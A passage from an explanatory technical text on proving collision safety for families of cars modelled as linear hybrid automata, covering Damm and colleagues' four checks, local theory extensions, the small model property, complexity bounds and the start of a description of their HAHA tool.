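- every state that satisfies Entry is an allowed starting state of the model, and
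- every jump and every topology update leads to a state that satisfies Entry.

A flow may leave the entry condition as long as the next jump or update restores it. Inner envelopes serve the same purpose for a single automaton.

An example is a line of the earlier two-mode followers (mode invariants at 20 and 60 metres, guards at 30 and 50 metres), without lane changes or updates. Runs may start with any gaps of at least 20 metres, and Entry is the condition that every gap is at least 20 metres.

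A car that has just switched modes always satisfies this. But Entry covers all cars, and it must hold after jumps from every state that the mode invariants permit. Suppose car F is in fall-back mode, 5 metres behind its front car. That mode's invariant sets only an upper limit, so it permits this state. If any other car now switches modes, F is still 5 metres behind after the jump, and Entry is false.

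No run that starts with gaps of at least 20 metres ever reaches this state, because a gap cannot shrink in fall-back mode. Damm and colleagues therefore also define a weaker version of the condition, in which only jumps and updates from mode-reachable states have to lead back to Entry. A state is mode-reachable if a single flow, possibly of length zero, leads to it from a state that satisfies Entry. F's state is not mode-reachable, so the example satisfies the weaker version.

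### Why four checks are enough

Damm and colleagues prove that a system with an exhaustive entry condition, in either variant, satisfies Entry → □ Safe exactly when it passes these checks:

| Check | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Entry | Every state that satisfies Entry also satisfies Safe |
| Flow | Safe stays true during every flow that starts in a state satisfying Entry |
| Jump | Safe stays true in every jump from a mode-reachable state |
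| Update | Safe stays true in every topology update from a mode-reachable state |

To see that the checks guarantee safety, take any run that starts in a state satisfying Entry. Induction shows that each of its states is both safe and mode-reachable:

- The starting state is safe by the entry check, and a flow of length zero makes it mode-reachable.
- If the next step is a flow, it begins either at the start of the run or directly after a jump or update. (A run never needs two flows in a row, since one longer flow can replace them.) In both cases it begins in a state satisfying Entry. The flow check then makes all of it safe, and its end is mode-reachable by definition.
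- If the next step is a jump or update, it begins in a state that is safe and mode-reachable by the induction hypothesis. The jump check or update check makes the new state safe. The new state also satisfies Entry, because the entry condition is exhaustive, and so it is mode-reachable.

The induction only ever meets jumps and updates from mode-reachable states, which is why the weaker variant is enough.

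Conversely, if one of the checks fails, the failure consists of a state satisfying Entry, perhaps a flow, and perhaps one jump or update. Every state satisfying Entry is an allowed starting state, so this sequence is a real run of the model. So if any run from an entry state, however long, becomes unsafe, then some run becomes unsafe within two steps. If some entry states were not allowed starting states, the checks would still prove safety, but a failed check could be a false alarm.

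A failed check is therefore more informative here than in an ordinary test for an inductive invariant, which may fail on a safe system because the property is not inductive. But somebody has to find an exhaustive entry condition. Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn use the special case in which a run may start in any state that the mode invariants permit. Every permitted state is then mode-reachable, and the checks on flows, jumps and updates become the ordinary test.

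### Replacing a flow by its two end points

The flow check concerns infinitely many moments, and so do the jump and update checks, because a flow may come before the jump or update. In a linear hybrid automaton, each condition on the rates of change has the form

a₁ẋ₁ + … + aₙẋₙ ≤ a,

where ẋ₁ is the rate of change of x₁ and the coefficients are constants. For a flow from time t₀ to time t₁, Damm and colleagues replace this condition by

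a₁(x₁(t₁) − x₁(t₀)) + … + aₙ(xₙ(t₁) − xₙ(t₀)) ≤ a · (t₁ − t₀)

and require the mode invariants at t₀ and t₁ only. For a car in approach mode, the speed limit of 100 becomes "the car advances by at most 100 · (t₁ − t₀) metres". The rule that it must be at least as fast as its front car becomes "the gap at t₁ is no larger than the gap at t₀".

Every real flow satisfies the new inequality. By the mean value theorem, a smoothly changing quantity's average rate of change over an interval equals its actual rate at some moment in the interval. The sum a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ never changes at a rate above a, so its average rate cannot be above a either.

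In the other direction, the straight-line argument for a single automaton also works for a whole family. Every variable of every car moves in a straight line between its two end values (linear interpolation). The argument needs convex mode invariants, meaning that an invariant true at both ends of a straight line is true all along it. Invariants also contain alternatives such as "front(i) is nil or the gap is at least 20", but pointers do not change during a flow, so the same alternative applies throughout.

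The safety property does not have to be convex. The all-pairs form isn't, because it allows two cars on one lane to be level with each other or 20 metres apart, but not 10. This is not a problem, because the check also covers every shorter flow.

Checking only the end points of a flow is not enough when a mode's invariant is non-convex. Suppose a mode allows gaps below 20 or above 40 metres. Gaps of 15 and 45 metres both satisfy the invariant, but no flow can get from one to the other without passing through 30 metres, which the invariant forbids. The end-point check would accept this impossible flow and might report a violation that cannot happen. Minopoli and Frehse, in *Non-convex Invariants and Urgency Conditions on Linear Hybrid Automata*, warn that allowing only convex invariants can be a major limitation if the automaton is meant to approximate a model with urgent transitions, which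 are jumps that must happen as soon as they are due.

### Many lane changes at the same instant

In a decoupled family, no car's jump can change the numbers in another car's guards. The jump check for such a family only needs to consider one car at a time, even though any number of cars can jump at once.

Suppose many cars jump simultaneously and the state goes from safe to unsafe. In the all-pairs form, the violation involves two particular cars. The other cars' jumps do not change these two cars' values, so the two cars' jumps alone cause the violation.

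The two cars can also jump one after the other, with no time in between, because the first jump doesn't affect the second car's guard. This sequence starts in a safe state and ends in an unsafe one, so one of the two jumps must lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. The state between the jumps satisfies Entry because a jump led to it, so it is mode-reachable. The jump check for single cars therefore finds the violation.

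Coupling breaks this argument. Suppose a road has three lanes, with car A in lane 1, car C beside it in lane 3, and the middle lane empty. Each car's guard lets it move to the middle lane if its sensor shows that the other car is not there, and the sensors always give the current lane. Both guards are true, so both cars can jump at the same instant and collide. If A jumps first, C's guard becomes false and C stays in lane 3. Each jump is safe on its own, so checking jumps one at a time misses the collision.

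With sensors that store their last measurement, the family is decoupled. After A jumps, C's sensor still shows A in lane 1, so C can jump too. That single jump leads from a safe state to a collision. Decoupling leaves the manoeuvre unsafe but lets a check of one car at a time find the danger.

This only works if the check includes jumps with outdated sensors. Damm and colleagues note that their theorem can also be restricted to certain runs, such as those with a sensor update directly before every lane change. C would then need another update before jumping after A, which would reveal A in the middle lane. But A and C could still jump simultaneously after a single update, so the step from many cars to one would need a new argument. On two lanes that argument is short, because two cars that arrive on lane 2 at the same instant both come from lane 1 and keep their distance from each other.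 On three lanes, the designer would also have to check pairs of lane changes.

### A lane change with fresh sensors

After these reductions, the jump check is a search for values that satisfy a single formula. A counterexample to the safety of a jump by car k needs all of the following:

- a state at t₀ that satisfies Entry
- a flow from t₀ to t₁, given by its end points, or no flow at all
- Safe is true at t₁
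- the guard of k's jump is true at t₁
- k's new values follow the reset and satisfy the invariant of the new mode, and all other cars keep their values
- Safe is false after the jump.

Damm and colleagues work through a simple case by hand. Here, "safe" means that no two cars are at the same position on the same lane, which is the case that the all-pairs form leaves out. Car k jumps from lane 1 to lane 2 directly after an update, so its pointers are correct. They then assume that two cars are at the same position on the same lane after the jump.

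If neither of them is k, the jump did not change either one, so they were already at the same position on the same lane before it. This contradicts the assumption that the earlier state was safe.

If one of them is k, call the other j. Car j did not change lanes, so it was already on lane 2. Since k's pointers are correct, no car on lane 2 is between sideback(k) and sidefront(k). This gives

pos(j) ≤ pos(sideback(k)) or pos(j) ≥ pos(sidefront(k)).

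The guard requires both of these neighbours to be at least d′ away from k, so j is also at least d′ away. If d′ is positive, j and k cannot be at the same position, so there is no counterexample.

In the earlier four-car example, A's side pointers gave C at −40 metres and E at 60, so every other car on lane 2 must be at −40 or further back, or at 60 or further ahead. With d′ = 25 metres, A has room. The same reasoning applies to the all-pairs form with a safe distance d_s, provided d′ is at least d_s.

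If only one side pointer is nil, all cars on lane 2 are on the other side of k, and the argument still works. If both are nil, lane 2 is empty and j cannot exist. Damm and colleagues' printed list of sensor conditions for this example omits the second case. Taken literally, the list allows a counterexample in which j is exactly beside k but k's sensors detect no cars. Adding the condition that lane 2 is empty whenever both side pointers are nil rules this out.

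The update rule for front counts only cars that are strictly ahead. If an implementation also used strict comparisons for sidefront and sideback, neither would report a car exactly alongside k, the car k most needs to detect.

### When jumps do not lead back to the entry condition

A solver can test whether an entry condition is exhaustive the same way it tests safety, by searching for an entry state that is not an allowed starting state, or for a jump or update after which Entry is false. But the test succeeds only if the model was built with the entry condition in mind. Damm and colleagues write that, in general, they can guarantee success only if every car is far enough from the next one after each update and each lane change.

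Damm and colleagues' own example shows how demanding this is. Its entry condition requires all pointers to be correct and every gap to be larger than d′, but a lane change immediately makes some pointers outdated. Keeping them all correct would require a global sensor update with every jump, which they consider clearly too restrictive.

Damm and colleagues suggest allowing a small error between sensor readings and true values instead. This suits stored positions, which become outdated gradually, but not lane numbers, which change by 1 in an instant. A car at 30 metres per second, for example, moves only 3 metres in 0.1 seconds. They therefore also ask for frequent sensor updates and for all affected cars to be refreshed together after a lane change. For Entry to be true after every jump, the lane change and this refresh have to count as one step, since Entry would be false between them.

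An ordinary switch between modes can also violate the distance condition in Entry. With the thresholds of the two-mode follower, d′ is 50 metres, but a car switches to fall-back mode at a gap of 30 metres or less. Entry is then false after the switch, so the next flow does not start in an entry state and the induction fails. Lowering the distance in Entry to 20 metres solves this, but the model must then also allow runs to start with gaps of 20 metres, so that every entry state is an allowed starting state.

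### Mode invariants that no car can break

A run contains only states that satisfy the mode invariants, so the flow check assumes that the invariant holds at t₁, when the flow ends. For approach mode, the check searches for a flow that ends with a gap below d_s, but the invariant requires that gap to be at least d. If d is at least d_s, no such flow exists, whatever the cars' speeds.

Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn's example of a water tank has the same feature. Below an alarm level, water flows into the tank and none flows out. The check shows that the tank cannot overflow in this mode if the alarm level is no higher than the overflow level. The inflow rate doesn't matter, because the model assumes that the tank switches to its other mode in time. In that mode, water also flows out and the invariant sets no upper limit on the water level, so the outflow must be at least as large as the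 inflow.

For cars, the assumption can hide a useless controller. Suppose a designer mistakenly lets the follower switch to fall-back mode only at gaps of 15 metres or less, while approach mode still requires at least 20. The follower can then never leave approach mode. All four checks still succeed, because the model has no run in which the gap falls below 20 metres. Once the gap reaches 20, time can continue only in runs where the follower gets no closer, although nothing in the controller makes it slow down. A real car with this controller would keep closing in and could crash.

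The theorem is correct about the model, but an engineer who wants to apply it to a real controller has to show several things separately:

- The controller leaves each mode before the mode's invariant becomes false.
- Whenever an invariant is about to become false, some jump is possible, and the car satisfies the invariant of the new mode.
- The car's actual speeds stay within the bounds given for each mode.
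- Sensor updates happen as often as the model says, and directly before a lane change if the proof relies on that.

The need to leave a mode in time brings back the physics that the linear model left out. The two-mode follower may start to fall back at 30 metres and must have done so by 20, which leaves 10 metres. Suppose the front car holds its speed while the follower closes in at c metres per second, reacts after ε seconds and then brakes at b m/s². The controller is fast enough if

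c·ε + c²/(2b) ≤ 10.

With b = 5 and c = 5, braking takes 2.5 metres and leaves 1.5 seconds to react. With c = 10, braking takes all 10 metres, so even an instant reaction leaves no margin. But the linear model allows approach speeds of up to 100 metres per second with the same thresholds. A proof about gradual braking, like the two-car theorem of Loos and colleagues, could justify larger thresholds.

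Software can help find the right moment to switch. In *Automatic Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Hybrid Automata*, Benerecetti, Faella and Minopoli (2011) give a procedure that computes controllers meeting a safety requirement, instead of assuming that the controller switches in time. The procedure works in rounds on sets of states described by linear inequalities. They prove that each round ends, but this doesn't guarantee that the whole procedure ends.

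## Why checking a few neighbouring cars is enough

To run the four checks, a solver has to choose which cars to substitute into the statements about every car, and following a pointer always gives it another car to try. Suppose the suspected violation is between car i₀ and its front car. Substituting i₀ into "every car is at least 20 metres behind its front car" gives an inequality that mentions front(i₀). Substituting front(i₀) gives one that mentions front(front(i₀)), and so on along the road. Even if a thousand substitutions produce no contradiction, the next one still could. Damm and colleagues use theorems from logic to show where the solver can stop.

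### Substituting only what is already there

Sofronie-Stokkermans (2005), in *Hierarchic Reasoning in Local Theory Extensions*, gives the general method. It starts with a base theory that a solver already handles, such as arithmetic on real numbers, and extends it with new functions and with axioms, which are general statements about those functions. For cars, the new functions are pos, lane and the sensor pointers. A concrete question is a list of statements about particular objects, for example "i₀ is not nil, front(i₀) is not nil, and the gap between them is less than 5 metres". The extension is

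- local if every question that contradicts the axioms already contradicts those instances of the axioms in which each expression starting with a new function occurs in the question or in the axioms
- stably local if every such question already contradicts the instances in which expressions from the question or the axioms take the place of the variables.

The two lists differ for the question about i₀. Substituting front(i₀) into the 20-metre rule produces front(front(i₀)), which doesn't occur in the question, so only the list for a stably local extension includes that instance. Neither list contains front(front(front(i₀))).

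One of Sofronie-Stokkermans' examples, with numbers added, can describe two cars that drive away from a junction in opposite directions. At time x they are f(x) and g(x) metres from the junction. The axioms limit how far each can move from its position at time 0:

|f(x) − f(0)| ≤ 30·|x| and |g(x) − g(0)| ≤ 20·|x|, for all x.

The claim is that the distance between the cars, f(x) + g(x), changes by at most 50·|x| metres. The proof has five steps:

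1. Negate the claim. A counterexample is a time c at which |f(c) + g(c) − f(0) − g(0)| > 50·|c|.
2. Substitute. The new functions occur only in f(c), f(0), g(c) and g(0), so c and 0 are the only values to substitute for x.
3. Name each function value by a constant: u for f(c), u₀ for f(0), w for g(c) and w₀ for g(0).
4. Add congruence instances. The names no longer show that equal arguments give equal values, so this has to be stated separately: if c = 0, then u = u₀ and w = w₀.
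5. Solve what is left, which contains neither functions nor "for all".

The inequalities in the last step are

|u − u₀| ≤ 30·|c|, |w − w₀| ≤ 20·|c| and |u + w − u₀ − w₀| > 50·|c|.

They contradict each other because the sum of two changes can't be larger than 30·|c| and 20·|c| together. This proves the claim for all x.

If the claim had been 45·|x| instead, the inequalities would have a solution, such as c = 1, u − u₀ = 30 and w − w₀ = 20. That solution fixes f and g only at times 0 and 1, and one might worry that the axioms fail at some other time. But f can keep the value f(0) at every other time, and g the value g(0). Both axioms are then true for all x, and the solution is a real counterexample. (The axioms don't require a car to move continuously.)

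Sofronie-Stokkermans proves a general result that explains why a finite list can be enough. For axioms of a suitable form, an extension is local if every partly defined function that satisfies the axioms wherever it is defined can be completed to a function that satisfies them everywhere. The idea of working with partly defined operations goes back to Skolem, who used it in 1920 for problems about lattices, a kind of algebraic structure.

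### Pointers with a nil test

For cars, the base theory combines linear arithmetic with equality between cars. Damm and colleagues use two results about extending this theory from *On local reasoning in verification* (Ihlemann, Jacobs and Sofronie-Stokkermans, 2008), one about axioms for pointers and the other about rules that update pointers.

The pointer result covers axioms of the form "for all cars, E or C". E is a list of alternatives, each an equation between cars, and C is a condition on numbers. Whenever the axiom uses a pointer or a number of some car, E must contain the alternative that this car is nil. The front-car form of the safety property fits this pattern:

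for every car i: i = nil, or front(i) = nil, or pos(front(i)) − pos(i) ≥ d_s.

Any set of such axioms gives a stably local extension. To see why, we can take a road on which the finite list of instances is true and delete every car that wasn't substituted. If a remaining car pointed to a deleted one, we set that pointer to nil. Pointers between remaining cars don't change.

Every axiom is still true for the remaining cars. If an instance used the position of a deleted car, that car's nil test is now true, which makes the instance true. If an instance was true because two pointers gave the same car, they still give the same car or are now both nil. There are no instances for the deleted cars, so the small road satisfies every axiom and still contains the suspected violation.

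The argument breaks down if an axiom requires a pointer not to be nil. Consider three axioms:

- Every car has a front car.
- Every car is at least 20 metres behind its front car.
- No car is beyond the 1,000-metre mark.

Together they rule out a car i₀ at position 0. The next car would have to be at least 20 metres along the road, the one after that at least 40, and the 51st car ahead of i₀ at least 1,020. Finding the contradiction takes all 51 of these cars. Substituting only i₀ produces no contradiction, because a front car at 20 metres satisfies every instance. On a road of 10 kilometres, the contradiction would take 501 cars. The number of substitutions needed therefore depends on the numbers in the axioms, so no list based only on the expressions in the question can be enough.

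The axiom "every car has a front car" causes the problem because it requires a new neighbour for each car, so deleting cars always makes it false for some remaining car. The nil-test pattern excludes this axiom because front(i) ≠ nil is a disequality, a statement that two things are different.

The pointer result builds on work about data structures in computer memory, where pointers link memory cells instead of cars. In *Data Structure Specifications via Local Equality Axioms*, McPeak and Necula give a complete decision procedure for axioms without disequalities, but only practical heuristics for the full language. A later paper on programs that manipulate such data structures, *A Logic and Decision Procedure for Predicate Abstraction of Heap-Manipulating Programs*, also notes that McPeak and Necula's procedure becomes incomplete once disequalities between pointers are added.

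### Updates with separate cases

A topology update introduces a new function, front′, for the pointer after the update. Its rule has several cases of the form "if condition φ is true of i, then front′(i) satisfies F". The update result requires that

- no two conditions can be true of the same car, and
- whenever a condition is true, at least one value satisfies the corresponding F.

The conditions and requirements may refer to the old pointers, positions and lanes, but not to any other car's new pointer. This restriction makes the extension local, so a solver needs the rule only for the cars whose new pointers appear in the question.

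The completion is easy here because, for every other car, at most one case applies, and that case has a suitable value to choose. The choices are independent because no car's rule refers to another car's new pointer.

This could fail if the cases overlap. Suppose one case sets front′(i) to nil if the gap is more than 100 metres, and another keeps the old front car if the gap is more than 50 metres. For a car with a gap of 120 metres, no new value satisfies both, so the update is impossible on any road that contains such a car. A check that never substituted that car would miss the conflict and could report a counterexample that the model doesn't allow.

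A short example shows the method at work. Let the safety property be that no car is its own front car. The suspected violation is a car i₀, not nil, with front′(i₀) = i₀. Only i₀'s new pointer occurs in it, so only i₀ needs to go into the update rule. That leaves three cases:

- i₀ refreshes its pointer and no car is ahead. Then front′(i₀) is nil, but i₀ is not.
- i₀ refreshes its pointer and some car is ahead. Then front′(i₀) is ahead of i₀, so pos(i₀) > pos(i₀), which is impossible.
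- i₀ doesn't refresh its pointer. Then front(i₀) was already i₀ before the update, which contradicts the assumption that the earlier state was safe.

The proof covers an update of any number of pointers in a single step.

Sometimes one round of substitution isn't enough. The rule for front contains the condition "some car is ahead of i₀" and the requirement that no car is closer than the new front car. The solver names one such car ahead c. The requirement still applies to every car k, so a second round substitutes the known cars, including c and front′(i₀), for k. Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn call this layering of theories a chain of local theory extensions. The solver first removes the functions that were added last, then solves what remains in the theory they extended.

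Jumps work similarly. If car k changes lanes, the new lane numbers follow a rule with two cases, one for k and one for all other cars.

### The flow check in full

Damm and colleagues illustrate the method with the front-car form and a flow in which every car is in approach mode. Let the smallest gap that approach mode allows be d = 10 metres and the safe distance be d_s = 5 metres. A counterexample is a flow from time t₀ to a later time t₁ in which some car i₀ has a gap of less than 5 metres at t₁.

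The violation mentions two cars, i₀ and front(i₀). Substituting both into the statements about every car brings in one more, front(front(i₀)), and the list ends there. Call the second car c₁ and the third c₂. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the three positions at the start of the flow, and q₀, q₁ and q₂ those at the end. The statements about every car become these inequalities:

| Statement | For i₀ | For c₁ |
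|---|---|---|
| Safe at the start | p₁ − p₀ ≥ 5 | p₂ − p₁ ≥ 5, unless c₂ is nil |
| Mode invariant at the start | p₁ − p₀ ≥ 10 | p₂ − p₁ ≥ 10, unless c₂ is nil |
| Mode invariant at the end | q₁ − q₀ ≥ 10 | q₂ − q₁ ≥ 10, unless c₂ is nil |
| At least as fast as the front car | q₀ − p₀ ≥ q₁ − p₁ | q₁ − p₁ ≥ q₂ − p₂, unless c₂ is nil |
| Speed between 0 and 100 | 0 ≤ q₀ − p₀ ≤ 100·(t₁ − t₀) | 0 ≤ q₁ − p₁ ≤ 100·(t₁ − t₀) |

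The suspected violation adds

q₁ − q₀ < 5.

An entry condition would add more inequalities, but the check succeeds without them. One of the congruence instances, for example, is that if i₀ and c₁ were the same car, then p₀ = p₁ and q₀ = q₁. The gaps in the first row rule out such equalities, so the cars are all different.

The mode invariant gives q₁ − q₀ ≥ 10 at the end of the flow, but a violation requires q₁ − q₀ < 5. This is a contradiction, so no flow in which every car is in approach mode can break the safety property.

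Cars can also be in fall-back mode, so the check must cover the combinations of modes, but only for i₀, c₁ and c₂. There are 2² = 4 combinations for two cars if c₂ is nil, and 2³ = 8 for three cars if c₂ is a car, for a total of 12.

In six of the 12, i₀ is in approach mode, and the contradiction is the same as before. In the other six, i₀ is in fall-back mode and so is at most as fast as c₁:

q₀ − p₀ ≤ q₁ − p₁, which means q₁ − q₀ ≥ p₁ − p₀.

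The gap at the end is therefore at least as large as the gap at the start, which was at least 5 metres. This again contradicts the assumption of a violation, so all 12 combinations are safe.

None of these contradictions involves c₂. The deletion argument explains why. Deleting c₂ from any three-car counterexample and setting front(c₁) to nil would leave a two-car counterexample. The eight three-car combinations are therefore redundant in this example, although the general method includes them.

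The inequalities have a solution with d = 3 instead of 10. Car c₁ stands still at 20 metres, and i₀ drives from 0 to 16 metres in one second. The final gap of 4 metres is allowed in approach mode but violates the safety property. A road with just these two cars is a complete counterexample, and no further substitution could remove it.

For the all-pairs form, the suspected violation is between i₀ and some other car j₀ on its lane, which need not be its front car. The substitutions are just as limited, but the inequalities about front(i₀) may not constrain the gap to j₀. Damm and colleagues note that this form can only be checked together with conditions that keep inaccurate pointers from affecting safety. Limiting the substitutions makes the check finite but doesn't compensate for a sensor that misses a car.

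### The entry check

For the entry check, take Damm and colleagues' condition that every pointer is correct and every gap is larger than d′. For the front pointer, it consists of two rules for every car i:

- If front(i) is nil, no other car on i's lane is level with i or ahead of it.
- If front(i) is not nil, it is on i's lane and more than d′ ahead of i. Any other car on this lane that is level with i or ahead of it is at least as far forward as front(i).

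The safety property is the all-pairs form. A violation consists of two cars on the same lane, i₀ behind and j₀ ahead, with

0 < pos(j₀) − pos(i₀) < d_s.

Substitute i₀ for i, and j₀ for the other car. By the first rule, front(i₀) can't be nil, because j₀ is ahead on the same lane. The second rule then gives

pos(front(i₀)) > pos(i₀) + d′ and pos(j₀) ≥ pos(front(i₀)).

Together these imply pos(j₀) − pos(i₀) > d′. If d′ ≥ d_s, this contradicts the violation, so every entry state is safe.

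The entry check succeeds exactly when d′ ≥ d_s. For example, it fails for d′ = 15 and d_s = 20 because a road with only two cars, 18 metres apart in the same lane and with correct pointers, satisfies the entry condition but isn't safe.

The expressions for cars in this check are i₀, j₀, front(i₀) and front(j₀), so a counterexample involves at most four cars. Each front pointer may or may not be nil, which gives 2² = 4 cases.

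This entry condition doesn't follow the nil-test pattern, because it requires front(i) to be non-nil whenever a car is ahead. We can still delete cars, but instead of setting pointers to nil, we must point each remaining car to the nearest remaining car ahead. Deleting cars never shrinks a gap, so every gap is still more than d′ and the entry condition remains true.

### The small model property

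These examples illustrate a general result. Damm and colleagues prove that a safety property with an exhaustive entry condition holds for the whole family exactly when it holds for all groups of cars up to a certain size. This small model property is a cutoff theorem for their model.

The size follows from the formulas. Let n_entry, n_safe, n_flow, n_jump and n_update be the number of expressions for cars, such as i or front(i), in the entry condition, the safety property, the flow conditions, the jump and the update rules. Let n_viol be the number in the suspected violation. Then it is enough to consider groups of at most

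(n_entry + n_safe + n_flow + 2·n_update) · n_viol + n_jump

cars. The factor 2 allows for conditions like "some car is ahead", each of which may require a name for one more car.

For a flow check with an entry condition about gaps to the front car, only the first three terms matter. The entry condition, the safety property and the flow conditions each contain two expressions, i and front(i). The violation also contains two, i₀ and front(i₀). The bound is therefore (2 + 2 + 2) · 2 = 12 cars, although the check involved only three. The bound is larger because it counts the same expression once for each formula that contains it.

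The bound does not depend on distances, speeds or the total number of cars. If the other formulas stay the same, it grows polynomially with the number of expressions that refer to cars in the safety property.

The proof has to go in both directions:

- From a large road to a small one. Suppose one of the four checks fails on a road with any number of cars, even infinitely many. All the statements about every car are true on that road, so their finitely many instances are true as well. Keep the cars that occur in these instances, and complete their pointers as in the deletion argument. The same check then fails for this small group.
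- From a small road to the whole family. Suppose a check fails for a small group. The instances are then true together with the violation. Because the extension is local or stably local, they can't hide a contradiction that only further substitutions would reveal. The complete formula therefore has a solution too, and the family as a whole isn't safe.

The result is consistent with the earlier example of late braking, in which six cars were safe but seven were not, because every line in that example had to start with gaps of 25 metres. The small model property requires an exhaustive entry condition, so a small group may start in any state that a long line can be in after a jump or update. A car whose front car has been deleted may also do anything that its mode permits without a front car, including whatever the deleted cars might have caused it to do. If two neighbours in a long line can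 get into danger within the model, a small group can start just before that happens.

### What the formulas must look like

The theorem depends on the form of the formulas. In each row of the table, the third column gives an example that meets the requirement, and the fourth column gives one that doesn't.

| Part of the model | Requirement | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family of cars | Linear and decoupled | The two-lane model | The same model with a guard that tests the front car's current lane |
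| Safety property | About all cars, with linear inequalities and a nil test for every car whose data it uses; no "there is a car" and no disequalities between cars | "Every car that has a front car is at least 20 metres behind it" | "If a car is ahead of i on its lane, then front(i) is not nil" |
| Entry condition | The same as for the safety property | "Every car that has a front car is at least 30 metres behind it" | "All pointers are correct" |
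| Topology update | Separate cases, each with at least one possible new value | The rule for front | A rule whose cases overlap and require different values |

The property in the last column of the safety row is reasonable to want, because it means that no sensor overlooks a car. It doesn't fit the pattern because it requires a pointer not to be nil.

The requirement for entry conditions excludes "all pointers are correct", the condition used in the worked entry check. Damm and colleagues therefore also allow entry conditions built like update rules, with separate cases for each pointer. They state the small model property only for conditions that follow the nil-test pattern, but remark that similar results hold for conditions built like update rules. For these, the substitution takes two rounds, and the number of cars remains polynomial.

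The all-pairs form also doesn't strictly fit the paper's definition, although the paper treats it as if it did. The definition asks for a conjunction of linear inequalities, while this form contains alternatives: the two cars are in different lanes, the first isn't ahead of the second, or the distance between them is large enough. The list of substitutions is still finite because the pointer result permits any condition on numbers, so the alternatives only give the solver more cases to check.

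A proof is still valid when a formula falls outside these patterns, because adding more instances cannot remove a contradiction already found among a few. This was the case in the update example, where the property "No car is its own front car" is a disequality between cars. The theorems matter when the solver finds no contradiction. If the formulas fit the patterns, the theorems guarantee that the solver's solution describes a real failure of the model. Otherwise, the solution may be a false alarm that one more substitution would have removed, like the car at position 0 on the 1,000-metre road.

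## What the automatic checks found and what they cost

If a model's formulas fit these patterns, each of the four checks concerns only a small group of cars. Damm and colleagues work out how long such a check can take in the worst case. They also built a program that runs the checks, and it found an unexpected collision in their two-lane model.

### What the worst case looks like

A counterexample is a short list of the cars in the group with their modes, positions, lanes and pointers, and a program can test in polynomial time whether these values satisfy the formula. Deciding whether one exists is therefore in NP. Strictly speaking, proving safety is in coNP, the class of problems where every "no" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, although Damm and colleagues place verification in NP in their summary. Testing whether an entry condition is exhaustive is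 also in coNP. A failed check gives engineers a traffic situation to examine, but a successful one may leave only a long record of cases that the solver ruled out.

Checking a family takes more computation than checking a single automaton because the family's formulas contain alternatives, such as "front(i) is nil or the gap is at least 20 metres", and the solver may have to try many combinations of them. Two special forms of constraint prevent the numerical alternatives from causing this problem.

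A Horn-disjunctive linear constraint is a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative is a linear inequality or a linear disequation (≠), and at most one of them is an inequality. An example is

lane(i) ≠ lane(j) or pos(j) − pos(i) ≥ 20.

Disequations add little difficulty because the solutions of a list of linear inequalities form a convex set. Each disequation removes only a thin slice, like a plane from a solid, and finitely many slices can't remove everything unless one of them contains the whole set. A solver can therefore test each disequation separately. If the inequalities force lane(i) and lane(j) to be equal, the first alternative in the example is impossible, so the solver adds the second to its list of inequalities and repeats the test. The number of rounds is at most the number of constraints. *Eight Maximal Tractable Subclasses of Allen's Algebra with Metric Time*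 describes an algorithm for such constraints that runs in polynomial time but takes a lot of computation, because it relies on linear programming, a method for solving systems of linear inequalities.

Ord-Horn constraints only compare variables, without any arithmetic. The usual form is

if x₁ = y₁ and … and xₙ = yₙ, then x₀ ≤ y₀.

Such a constraint can require one car to be behind another, but it can't specify a distance, such as 20 metres. Damm and colleagues also write ≤ in the premises, which describes a broader class. Ord-Horn constraints come from research on reasoning about time. According to *A Fast Algorithm and Datalog Inexpressibility for Temporal Reasoning* (2008), Bürckert and Nebel used them to identify a class of questions about time intervals that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.

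Damm and colleagues prove that if all the numerical conditions in a model are Horn-disjunctive, or all are Ord-Horn, each case of a check takes polynomial time. A case specifies the mode of every car in the group and which pointers are nil. For sensor updates, the result also requires rules with separate cases. The number of cases still grows exponentially. With two modes, a group of k cars has 2^k combinations of modes, and each pointer that may or may not be nil doubles the number of cases.

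This makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable, meaning solvable in polynomial time when a chosen measure of the input is fixed. Here the measure is the number of expressions for cars in the safety property, together with the largest number of variables in an update rule. Damm and colleagues also treat the numbers of modes, jumps and pointers as constants. The number of cars on the road is not among these quantities. The earlier flow check had 12 cases for a road of any length. The general bound in that example is a group of 12 cars, which has only 4,096 combinations of modes before counting the pointers.

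### Where the two-lane model fits

The modes, guards and jumps of the two-lane model have the Horn-disjunctive form, and so does the front-car form of the safety property. The all-pairs form does not, because it contains two inequalities:

lane(i) ≠ lane(j), or pos(j) ≤ pos(i), or pos(j) − pos(i) ≥ d_s.

The rule for updating front has the same problem. It requires every car k to be in another lane, or not ahead of i, or at least as far forward as i's new front car.

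Constraints with such alternatives are generally hard to check. *Essential Convexity and Complexity of Semi-Algebraic Constraints* (2012) shows that if a class of constraints built from linear inequalities contains all the linear ones and some with no Horn-disjunctive equivalent, testing satisfiability is NP-hard. This means no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the whole class unless every problem in NP has one.

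For a small group of cars, this is less serious. Once the order of the cars along the road is known, one of the two inequalities is settled. If j is not ahead of i, the condition is true; otherwise, only the last alternative matters. Four cars have 75 possible orders, counting ties, and a solver could go through them one by one. The number of orders depends only on the size of the group.

Unknown constants raise the cost only in certain places.

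| Unknown constants | General linear conditions | Horn-disjunctive or Ord-Horn conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Search for a counterexample in NP | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Only bounds on positions and gaps, such as d and d_s | Search for a counterexample in NP | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Coefficients, or bounds on speeds | Exponential time | Exponential time |

The condition "gap ≥ d" stays linear when the distance d is unknown, but an unknown top speed makes the flow condition non-linear, as it does for a single automaton. The solver must then use methods for polynomial inequalities. Computing which values of the constants make a system safe, rather than checking given conditions on them, also takes exponential time in general.

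All of these results are upper bounds on how long the best method needs in the worst case. They do not show that a particular road model takes that long. For unknown speeds, a better bound than the exponential one is known, since Canny showed in 1988 that polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution.

### From a description of a car to an answer

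Damm and colleagues implemented the checks in a program called HAHA (Hierarchic Analysis of Hybrid Automata). It works with two others, H-PILoT and the SMT solver Z3:

1. A user describes the modes, jumps and update rules in an XML file. HAHA turns this description and the safety property into the formulas for the four checks.
2. H-PILoT carries out the substitutions that the theorems on local theory extensions prescribe. The result contains no "for all" and no pointers, only names for cars and numbers.
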